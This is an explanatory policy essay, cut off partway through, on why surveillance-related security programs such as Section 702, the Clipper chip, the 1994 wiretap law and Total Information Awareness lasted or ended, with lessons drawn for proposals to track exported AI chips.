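# Why surveillance-adjacent security programs survive or die, and the lessons for monitoring AI computing power

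## What counts as a surveillance-adjacent program, and what counts as survival

Governments run many security programs that give officials information they did not have before, such as who phoned whom, who really owns a company, and which laboratories store anthrax. A few of these programs have lasted for decades, while others ended within days of the public hearing about them. The newest proposals concern the computing power behind artificial intelligence. Members of the US Congress want a way to check that advanced chips stay where the exporter said they would go. Whether such a scheme would last depends on politics as much as engineering, and most of the evidence comes from older programs unrelated to AI.

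A surveillance-adjacent program is a security program that gives the state, or firms acting for it, new information about private activity, and that is not a warrant-based search of a named suspect. The word "adjacent" fits because many of these programs officially serve another purpose. For example, the US government licenses laboratories that hold dangerous germs to keep thieves from getting the germs, and it learns who works there as a by-product.

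### A clear case and two borderline ones

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 to a 1978 law on spying inside the United States, is a clear case. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the process. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification describing how agencies would choose targets, limit the handling of Americans' information and search what they had gathered. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the certification and either ordered changes or approved it for up to a year. The government could then direct phone and internet companies to help. The agencies chose the individual targets, who numbered hundreds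 of thousands a year according to Michigan Public (2026), and also collected what Americans wrote or said to them.

A targeted wiretap falls outside the class because police suspect a particular person, a judge finds probable cause, and the order covers that person's line. The Supreme Court did not always read the Constitution to require this. Law professor Christopher Slobogin recounts in a Brookings paper that the Court used to ask only whether the government had trespassed, so tapping a phone from the outside line was not a search, but touching a house's baseboard with a microphone was. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents had bugged a phone booth without a warrant, the Court held that covert interception counts as a search. A law that makes every phone company build its network so that police can tap it does belong in the class, because it changes what the state can hear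 from everyone.

Building inspections are harder to classify. Inspectors come to correct hazards rather than gather evidence, and the Supreme Court at first let them in without a warrant for that reason, according to the encyclopedia entry *Administrative Search*. The Court reversed itself in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) and required a warrant, but an inspector can get one based on facts about a whole neighbourhood, such as the age of the buildings, without any suspicion of the householder. The Court gave commercial warehouses the same protection that day and loosened the rule for some businesses in 1987, according to LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches*.

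Friedman and Stein (2016), in *Redefining What’s “Reasonable”*, group housing inspections with airport security and drunk-driving roadblocks. None of these searches starts from a suspect, so requiring "cause" cannot protect people from arbitrary searches. In place of cause, they propose generality, meaning that the government searches everybody or picks people at random. They concede that the line around this group is blurry, since a roadblock meant to deter drunk drivers also catches them.

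The class includes inspections of laboratories that store dangerous germs and of foreign warehouses that are supposed to hold American AI chips. It still excludes ordinary housing inspections, because they are neither new nor security programs.

### Authority, money and use

A program that "survived" may have kept its legal authority, its funding or its actual use. Programs keep some of these while losing others more often than one might expect.

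Section 702 is the current example. Congress let it expire on 12 June 2026, yet the collection goes on. The surveillance court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, points out that the law's transition rules keep them valid for their full year. The agencies can therefore continue under the existing certifications until March 2027 but cannot start a new cycle. After that they would generally need an individual order for each target. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, and that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon opposes them unless the bill contains major reforms.

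By contrast, the National Security Agency stopped its call-records program in early 2019. Under a 2015 law, the agency could obtain a court order requiring phone companies to hand over records of who had called a suspected number, and then of who had called those people. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reports that the agency had weighed the program's intelligence value against its costs and repeated problems with the accuracy and legality of the data. The legal authority did not expire until 15 March 2020, so the program was lawful but inactive for about a year.

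Money has its own logic. Congress normally decides in two steps, passing one law to create a program and another, each year, to pay for it. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that this order is mostly a matter of House and Senate rules. If Congress funds a program whose funding authorisation has lapsed, the spending law is sufficient legal basis for carrying on. This happens constantly. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), counted 1,447 funding authorisations that had expired before the start of 2026, and 512 of them went with $494 billion of spending for that year. An expired authorisation of funding is therefore poor evidence that anything has ended. (The Section 702 lapse was more serious, because there the power itself expired.)

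Conversely, Congress can order an agency to do something and then refuse to fund it. The agency may not use its other accounts to make up the difference, but, as Saturno notes, a shortage of funds alone does not repeal the duty. The program therefore remains law, although nobody carries it out.

A fourth outcome is that the technology continues under another name or owner. Parts of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project, survived this way after Congress cut off its money in 2003. Something similar could happen to Section 702. On 6 June, six days before the lapse, two committee chairmen asked the secretary of state to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Tracking only program names would therefore overcount deaths. A better test of survival is whether officials can still see the same kind of activity.

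Federal programs do die, contrary to folklore. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that two University of Chicago political scientists, Howell and Berry, examined all 2,059 programs that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, with higher rates when control of Congress changed party. Political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that a program has a four to five percent chance of dying or mutating in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of new programs die or mutate within a decade.

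Age alone may not protect these programs either. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians end an agency only after they have learned about it, so the risk of termination should not fall steadily from the first day. On that account, a cancellation within days is highly unusual. The famous cases are a skewed sample, since few people write histories of screening rules that quietly stayed in place.

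### Who can stop a program

A veto point is a person, body or market that can stop a program by refusing to approve, fund, buy or comply with it. The American system has at least six, and they do not all act on the same thing.

Of those who can end a program, the agency that runs it is the easiest to overlook. The call-records program stopped in 2019 without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. The president can order an agency to stop a program, or withdraw an executive order that the program rests on. Presidents can also resist attempts by Congress to stop a program. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* describes how the executive branch scrutinises the conditions that Congress attaches to funding and sometimes declares them not binding.

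Congress has two tools. It can change the law, including by letting a law with an expiry date lapse. Or it can use a spending bill, typically with a clause providing that "none of the funds" may go to a certain purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* describes this kind of clause. The second tool is often quicker because spending bills have to pass every year anyway.

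Courts matter less for this class of program than an outsider would guess. *Disentangling Administrative Searches* (Primus 2011) explains that when a search has a regulatory purpose, judges weigh the government's interest against the intrusion, without requiring probable cause or a warrant, and almost always uphold the search. Opponents of a program therefore usually have to win outside court. Primus thinks judges are far too lenient and blames the Supreme Court for merging "dragnet" searches, which cover everyone in a place or activity, with searches of groups that have reduced privacy rights, such as probationers.

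A program may also need the cooperation of firms and buyers, whose power over it depends on whether they can refuse. In 2008, when the predecessor of Section 702 had lapsed, Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it, but the surveillance court held that the directive was still valid. A company that defies such an order risks contempt of court, whereas a manufacturer can decline to put a government-designed encryption chip in its telephones without penalty.

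Foreign governments hold the last of the six whenever the monitored item is sold or used abroad. They can ban a product that sends data to the U.S. government, or keep American inspectors out.

### Seven questions

We can compare cases as different as a phone-records database and a DNA order form only by asking the same questions about each. The call-records program illustrates these questions.

1. Whose activity is watched? In 2018 alone the agency collected records covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Most belonged to people whom nobody suspected of anything.
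2. Who must cooperate, and can they refuse? The phone companies, and under a court order they could not.
3. Who pays? Here it was the taxpayer, at over $100 million in three years. In other programs the cost lands on the firms, which then have a reason to fight.
4. What is the legal basis? A specific statute with an expiry date, plus court orders. Other programs have rested on an agency's general powers or on a voluntary standard.
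5. Who first described the program to the public? The public learned of the call-records collection that preceded the 2015 law from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, so its officials were explaining themselves from the start.
6. Does it demonstrably work? The program produced 15 intelligence reports. That is a countable result, which many security programs never have, and it was a bad one.
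7. Did a crisis intervene? The earlier collection began within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. No attack on that scale came along in 2019 to rescue its successor.

### Chips, data centres, rented computing and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The best known are the graphics processing units, or GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia. A data centre is a building that holds thousands of chips and provides the power and cooling they need. Many users rent chips from a cloud company and send it their work over the internet, possibly from a country to which the chips themselves could not legally be sent. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without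 its developer's consent. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for computing power.

Monitoring chips means tracking where they are, while monitoring rented computing means knowing who the customer is, and monitoring weights means knowing who has a copy. Chip location is the furthest along. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines US export controls, the rules that require a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries. The Chip Security Act would require a way of verifying where exported chips are, and one option is a chip that responds to location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill,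 that the company could track its chips, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The second and sixth questions are therefore in dispute before the program exists.

### The cases

| Case | Dates | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | 1993–1996 | Abandoned |
| Wiretap-ready phone networks | 1994 law | In force |
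| Total Information Awareness | 2002–2003 | Defunded; parts continued in secret |
| Policy Analysis Market | July 2003 | Cancelled within a day of the outcry |
| Bank "Know Your Customer" rule | Proposed 1998 | Withdrawn 1999; identity checks became law in 2001 |
| Company-ownership reports | 2021 law | Cut back to foreign companies, 2025 |
| Licences for dangerous germs and toxins | 1996 law | In force |
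| Chemical plant security rules | 2007–2023 | Authority lapsed |
| BioWatch air sampling in cities | From 2003 | Outlasted two decades of criticism |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Voluntary from 2010; funding condition drafted 2024 | White House ordered a rewrite, 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Bill since May 2025 | In talks over the annual defence bill, November 2026, according to Rehman |

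## The Clipper chip and the 1994 wiretap law

In 1993 and 1994 the Clinton administration asked for two new ways to listen to telephone calls. One was Clipper, a government-designed chip that would encrypt (scramble) calls while federal agencies kept copies of the keys. The other was a law requiring telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. Both responded to the FBI's worry that digital equipment would soon make court-approved wiretaps useless. The chip had failed by 1996, but the law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), is still in force.

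The two programs had the same purpose, came in the same year under the same president, and faced largely the same opponents. Time (1994) described critics attacking the chip and the telephone bill together as "Big Brotherly tools". Jerry Berman, who then ran the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group for computer users, criticised both in one appearance before a House subcommittee on 3 May 1994, according to EFF's archive. The comparison is imperfect because the law demanded less than the chip did, and because Congress wrote the law while the executive branch ran Clipper alone.

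### One encrypted call

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work. The usual commercial method at the time, the Data Encryption Standard, had 56-bit keys. Clipper's keys had 80 bits, so trying them all would take about 17 million times as long.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested, describes what would happen if two people made a secure call on Clipper telephones while police were tapping one of them.

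1. The telephones agreed on a session key, an 80-bit number for that call alone. They used a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two machines can arrive at a shared secret over a line that other people can hear.
2. Each chip encrypted its user's speech with the session key, using a classified algorithm named Skipjack.
3. Each chip also sent a "law enforcement access field". This held the session key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip (the unit key), plus the chip's serial number and a check value. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key", which was the same in every Clipper chip.
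4. The police, listening under a court order, heard noise. They had the family key, so they could open the field and read the serial number, but the session key inside was still locked.
5. They took the serial number and their court authorisation to two government offices, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Each office held one component of that chip's unit key and released it.
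6. The police combined the components into the unit key, unlocked the session key and decrypted the call. One unit key opened both sides of the conversation, because both chips used the same session key.

The access field was F[U[S], serial number, check value], where S is the session key, U the unit key, F the family key, and U[S] means "S encrypted with U". Each of the two components of U was itself 80 bits long, and the police had to add them bit by bit to recover U, so a thief who stole one component would learn nothing about the key.

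Key escrow means holding keys with a third party for release to the government under legal authority. In this design, its safety depended on procedure as much as on mathematics. The chip's unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it once could decrypt every call made on that telephone, past or future. When a commenter pointed this out to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that issued the standard for the chip, the agency replied that rules for handling the keys would deal with the problem and that those rules were outside the standard. NIST also estimated that a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend would need one to four years to get through the casing of one current chip.

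### From the announcement to the standard

By June 1994, the National Security Agency (NSA) had worked on key escrow for about five years (NIST, 1994). The idea reached the FBI's leadership under the first President Bush. Discourse Magazine's *Sinking the Clipper Chip* (2025) quotes a December 1992 memo in which an FBI analyst warned the director that the incoming administration might disavow the "exploitable" chip if news of it got out during the presidential transition.

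The Clinton administration adopted the Clipper chip. On 16 April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a "voluntary program" to improve the privacy of telephone calls while meeting the needs of law enforcement. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its secure telephones. The government also planned to create demand through its own purchases. A directive in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993) told the attorney general to buy encryption devices with money from a Justice Department fund of seized assets. One citizen objected that this would let the purchases bypass Congress, and NIST replied that Congress could review the fund at any time.

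NIST published the proposed standard in July 1993 and invited comments. In its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST counted replies from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry and individual comments opposed the standard, though NIST gave no exact split. These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because EFF had collected 225 of the 298 non-government comments as e-mails and forwarded them, and more than 80 percent of the 298 repeated EFF's points.

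The complaints from inside the government are harder to attribute to a campaign. Seven federal organisations said that NIST had published too little about how the escrow system would work, and one refused its support because it might have to replace equipment. A member of NIST's own advisory board on computer security and privacy called the notice "content-free". NIST had not named the two key holders, and answered that choosing them was the attorney general's job and had no bearing on a technical standard.

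The commerce secretary approved the standard in February 1994, and it took effect on 11 March. An agency must answer objections raised in a comment period, but objectors cannot veto its decision. At the same time, the attorney general named the key holders, including NIST. At a hearing in May, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont complained that two federal agencies would hold keys to a citizen's telephone "before any wiretap order has been issued", in testimony collected by Elon University. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and another $16 million a year to run.

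A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans, conducted by Yankelovich Partners and published in March, found that two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps. After the pollsters described Clipper, 80 percent opposed it. Few respondents can have known much about the chip beforehand, so the 80 percent figure depends heavily on that description. The two-thirds figure is more reliable, and it counted against the telephone bill as much as against the chip. Congress still passed the telephone bill seven months later, so public opinion about wiretapping does not explain why the two programs fared differently.

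### Why the buyers decided it

The standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies, so the program depended on sales. The American Law Division of the Congressional Research Service advised in October 1994 that the government would need new legislation to impose Clipper on anyone outside federal computer systems.

The Clipper plan also depended on very large sales. One industry organisation and 20 individuals had told NIST that criminals were unlikely to buy a telephone to which the government held the keys. NIST answered that the administration wanted to spread the devices widely and make strong encryption affordable. The plan would catch criminals only if escrowed telephones became so common that criminals ended up with them too. Opponents could infer that if the chip sold poorly, the government would have a motive to ban the alternatives. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals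 asked for guarantees against such a ban, and NIST replied that the administration would propose no new limits on encryption, which left the plan dependent on willing customers.

Secrecy made the chip harder to sell. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected that they could not evaluate its classified algorithm, Skipjack. NIST said the algorithm had to stay secret because otherwise manufacturers could build devices that used Skipjack without the escrow feature. The argument was sound for the government's purposes, but it meant that buyers had to take the word of the agency that wanted to be able to listen. Several independent experts with security clearances examined Skipjack in 1993 and reported no shortcut much faster than trying every key, though the National Research Council describes their review as limited by time and resources.

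By early 1996, the Council found, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units of its secure telephone, the Surity 3600. That total covers four models, though writers sometimes take it for the number of Clipper phones. Model C had only the Clipper chip, and its buyers were mainly US government customers. Model F had only an exportable algorithm of AT&T's own, and Model P added a stronger one that AT&T could not export. Model S had all three. So only some of the phones sold, an unknown share, had a key in escrow. The models could work with one another because two telephones selected an algorithm they had in common at the start of each call, so a customer lost very little by buying a Surity phone without Clipper.

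Anyone with a computer could get strong encryption for free. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail and files, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over possible export violations and dropped the case in January 1996. PGP did not compete directly with a telephone chip, and most people encrypted neither their calls nor their e-mail. But it needed no extra hardware, whereas a programmed Clipper chip cost about $30, according to The Register's *Remember the Clipper chip?*. Because PGP was available, the government could not make escrow a condition of getting good encryption.

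Foreign customers, such as a German bank or a French ministry, had the least reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. Eight industry organisations and 28 individuals warned NIST that the standard would hurt American firms abroad, and the agency replied that the firms remained free to make other products. AT&T did so with its Model F. Much of the computer industry opposed Clipper, including Apple, IBM and Microsoft, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered more than 50,000 signatures on a petition against it, according to Discourse Magazine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, publicly described a flaw in the escrow design, which further undermined the scheme.

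(Nvidia brought up the Clipper story in 2025 when it argued against tracking and shut-off features in AI chips.)

### Escrow without the chip

The administration stopped insisting on a hardware chip long before it gave up on key escrow. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Maria Cantwell, a first-term representative from Washington state whose bill would have freed encryption software from export controls. He said the government would look for a kind of escrow for computer networks that could run in software, use unclassified algorithms and let private firms hold the keys. In August 1995 officials offered to allow exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved agents kept copies of the keys. Critics called this "Clipper II". That December, according to the National Research Council, officials were still debating what "properly escrowed" meant.

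A third plan, in May 1996, would have built escrow into the system for verifying the identity of key owners online. That October, Gore offered a narrower bargain that let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", the new name for escrow. Each version required less of industry than the one before, but none attracted many firms. In December 1997, a federal advisory committee was still drafting a key-recovery standard to replace the Clipper one.

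Foreign governments, like foreign customers, had little enthusiasm for escrow. American officials lobbied the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of rich countries, to endorse it, but the guidelines the organisation adopted in March 1997 left the decision to each country.

The National Research Council published its study in May 1996. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and had received classified briefings, so officials could not easily reply that critics would think differently if they knew the secrets. The committee judged that the public could debate the whole policy adequately without classified information. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States. It wanted export controls relaxed step by step but not abolished, with 56-bit products made easy to export at once. Because nobody had experience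 running an escrow system on a large scale, it thought the government should try the technology in its own offices before promoting it aggressively to others.

The Clipper standard remained in effect for almost two more decades, so the program lost its legal authority last, long after anybody had a use for it. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) carries a note that the agency withdrew it as obsolete on 19 October 2015.

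### Export rules and code as speech

The government's one real means of influence was export control. Until the end of 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 the department quickly approved ordinary software with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key is 65,536 times easier to find than a 56-bit one. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of campus computers.

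These export rules did not restrict sales inside the United States. But software companies preferred to make one product for the whole world, so the rules also limited the strength of the encryption Americans could buy. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, did ship two versions, a strong one for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Officials also kept offering easier export in exchange for escrow, so critics thought it dishonest to call escrow "voluntary", as Discourse Magazine recounts.

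Three people challenged the rules in court, arguing that computer code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship in advance.

- Philip Karn, an engineer, got permission to export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it. The State Department then refused to let him export a floppy disk containing the same programs. A district judge sided with the government in 1996, and an appeals court sent the case back the next year because the rules had changed.
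- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court then set that opinion aside in order to rehear the case, and never decided it.
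- Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. He lost in the district court in 1998. The Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new export rules.

No appeals court ruling that struck down the export rules survived. But the courts left the principle that source code is protected speech, which would matter for any attempt to stop people from publishing model weights.

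Other pressures were at least as strong. In July 1998 EFF broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000, so the key length the government had conceded two years earlier no longer protected much. Foreign companies were selling stronger products. More than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill that would have lifted most of the controls. The administration announced in September 1999 that it would loosen them, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. After a single technical review, a company could export retail encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world, though not to embargoed countries. People could post source code online if they notified the government. The timing suggests that officials wanted to write the new rules themselves before Congress or the Ninth Circuit did, though the pressures can't be ranked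 exactly from the record.

The Commerce Department took over export controls on encryption at the end of 1996. The bureau that loosened those rules in 2000 is now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of AI chips.

### What the telephone companies had to build

The wiretap law began as badly as Clipper. In 1992 the FBI circulated a draft that would have covered nearly every kind of electronic communication, including computer networks, but could not find a sponsor in Congress. Louis Freeh, who became the bureau's director in September 1993, lobbied members in person for a narrower bill. Leahy, who was attacking Clipper at the time, sponsored it in the Senate. Both chambers passed it without a recorded vote, and President Clinton signed it on 25 October 1994.

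FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the carriers, summarises the duties. A carrier's network has to be able to do four things:

- intercept one subscriber's communications
- supply the call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, that the carrier can reasonably get
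- deliver both to the government
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of everybody whom the order does not cover

The law bars police agencies from requiring any particular equipment or design. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as complying. Section 105 prohibits anyone from starting a tap inside a carrier's switching premises without lawful authority and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

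Congress authorised $500 million to pay carriers for changing equipment they had installed before 1995, but provided none of it until late 1996. Carriers had to pay most of the cost for newer equipment. They had four years to comply, and the FCC later extended the deadline to June 2000 because the standard and the equipment were not ready. Carriers and the FBI also fought over how much the networks had to provide. The FCC granted the bureau six of nine extra features in 1999, an appeals court threw out four of the six in 2000, and the FCC restored them in 2002. Despite years of delays and disputes, the program never came close to being cancelled.

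Two exemptions did much to help the bill pass. The first covered "information services", which then meant e-mail and online services such as America Online, so the young internet industry had little reason to oppose the bill. The second covered encryption. A carrier need not decrypt a message that its customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the means to undo it. Congress thus declined to require the government access to encrypted messages that Clipper was designed to provide. EFF, which led the opposition to the chip, negotiated the bill's terms with its sponsors and eventually called the result much less intrusive than the FBI's earlier drafts. Other privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, continued to oppose the bill.

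People who disliked Clipper could refuse to buy it, and most people didn't buy it. They couldn't opt out of CALEA, which changed the telephone companies' switches and made no visible difference to customers. The companies that had to comply were regulated, needed the FCC's goodwill, and could expect to recover some of their costs. Their industry had also carried out wiretaps for decades. The bill could also be described, mostly accurately, as preserving a power the police already had, whereas Clipper would have put a new government-held key inside a product that people bought to keep others out.

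The exemption for information services later shrank. The law lets the FCC treat a service as a carrier if it replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and the FCC finds that doing so is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used that clause to cover broadband companies that own their lines and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It did this without a vote in Congress, eleven years after Congress had reassured the internet industry. Universities and others sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2006 by two votes to one. Messaging apps that do not connect to the telephone network are still not covered.

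### Salt Typhoon

Engineers had warned from the start that others could exploit access built for the police. The clearest American evidence came thirty years later, in autumn 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Chinese state, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (FBI and CISA, 2024) confirmed on 13 November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. The targets included the telephones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign.

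People disagree about how far the wiretap systems were to blame for the Salt Typhoon hack. Cantwell, by then a senator and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* that the systems "became an open door for Chinese intelligence". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also attributes the hack's success to them. But in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had reached the CALEA systems but had not necessarily come in through them. At two of the victims, investigators found that the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap equipment.

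The FBI has an interest in defending the law, and two victims are a small sample. But the FBI was describing forensic findings, and the FCC also traced the break-ins to publicly known software weaknesses that the companies could have fixed. On that evidence, the wiretap systems were a valuable target for intruders who were already inside the networks. That is a serious harm, since a foreign intelligence service can learn from a list of lines under surveillance which of its agents the FBI has found. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that the break-ins would not have happened without CALEA.

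Officials first said the campaign had hit about 80 telephone and internet providers in the United States and abroad. By 2025 the FBI's figure was more than 200 American organisations, with targets in 80 countries. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said the hackers were probably keeping the stolen data "in perpetuity" for later use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). It is still uncertain whether they have left the American networks. AT&T and Verizon hired the security firm Mandiant to examine their systems, then refused to give Congress Mandiant's assessments, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*.

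The government's own copy of such data was no safer. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on an unclassified system that stores records of whom surveillance targets call and who calls them. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the intruders probably saw targets' phone numbers. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". Press reports suggest China was responsible, though the government has not said so publicly.

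An argument followed about who should secure the networks. In January 2025, five days before the change of president, the FCC ruled that section 105 already required carriers to protect their whole networks against unlawful interception. It said carriers would probably fail in that duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and in November 2025, under a Republican majority, it did. The majority held that section 105 covers only interception inside a carrier's switching premises and that the FCC could not enforce its January reading without first making formal rules. The majority also preferred voluntary commitments carriers had made since the hack. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, objected that the hack had shown how little incentive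 companies have to fix such weaknesses.

Congress has been no stricter so far. In September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, reported on a bipartisan bill for voluntary best practices and independent certification. In November, Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, revealed that a report CISA commissioned in 2022 had found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks, and that CISA had kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim is hard to verify. The hackers used one weakness the report had identified, the old signalling protocol SS7, for some early reconnaissance, but two former officials told Gallagher that it was not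 how they got in.

None of this has threatened the duty to build wiretap access, which remains law, and the access is still used daily. But the FBI has changed its advice to the public. In 1993 it wanted a key to every encrypted telephone, and it now recommends that Americans use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient hold the keys.

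## Total Information Awareness: defunded in public, continued in secret

The Clipper chip needed customers, and too few people wanted it. Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research project of 2002 and 2003, depended instead on money from Congress. Its opponents sought to end that funding and succeeded in September 2003. Parts of the project then continued under other names with classified funding.

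### What the office set out to build

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to develop military technology, created its Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the attacks of 11 September. In August, the office's head, retired admiral John Poindexter, told a DARPA conference that terrorists planning an attack must carry out transactions, and that these leave traces. The records of interest might include credit card purchases, pilot's licences and science degrees, according to Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* (2002). Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, compared the idea to sonar, which recognises a submarine by its sound.

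The fullest description is DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). TIA itself, with a planned budget of $53.8 million over three years, would join up software from the office's other projects. DARPA expected it to work roughly like this:

1. A "red team" of experienced analysts would invent possible attacks and list the transactions each one required, such as plane tickets for a scouting trip, payment for special training, or materials for a bomb.
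2. Analysts would search for those patterns in databases that their agencies could lawfully use.
3. Other software would look for links among the people, places and events that the search turned up.
4. Analysts from different agencies would meet in online rooms, argue over competing explanations and discard false leads.
5. Officials would receive the remaining explanations, with options for preventing an attack.

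A component named Genisys would let an analyst query many separate databases as if they were one, while the records stayed with their owners. DARPA presented this as a protection, since the government would not hold a giant database. But it conceded that TIA's tools could remove the "practical obscurity" that scattered records have because they take so much work to gather.

DARPA ran two kinds of test. In one, nine military and intelligence organisations, including the NSA and the CIA, tried early tools on intelligence they already held, such as data from detainees from Afghanistan. In the other, contractors used invented data to study whether transaction records that the government did not already have would help find terrorists. Software created about 10 million imaginary people who phoned one another, travelled and shopped, and experts playing terrorists hid the preparations for simulated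 attacks among billions of ordinary transactions.

DARPA could therefore say that it was not compiling files on Americans. But if the system had succeeded in the imaginary world, agencies would have had a reason to ask for the real records. DARPA promised a legal and policy review if that happened. Jay Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued that a working system would have to keep records of everyone's activities, because investigators would want to see what a suspect had done before anyone suspected him.

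The office also paid for research on privacy protection. The Palo Alto Research Center, formerly part of Xerox, worked on a "privacy appliance", a tamper-resistant device, controlled by an oversight authority, that would sit between analysts and a database. It would strip out names, reveal them only when the evidence justified it and somebody had authorised it, and keep a permanent log of every search. Because several harmless facts can together identify a person, the researchers also planned software that would measure how much an analyst had learned and, past a set threshold, withhold further data until somebody approved its release.

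DARPA planned to spend $13.8 million on this privacy protection work. That was about 6 percent of the roughly $227 million it planned to spend from 2002 to 2005 on the nine programs it considered sensitive for privacy, including this one.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The main technical objection to such a system is that terrorists are very rare. Suppose a country of 300 million people has 1,000 real targets, and a test flags 99 percent of them and clears 99 percent of everyone else.

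- True alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- False alarms: 299,999,000 × 0.01 = 2,999,990

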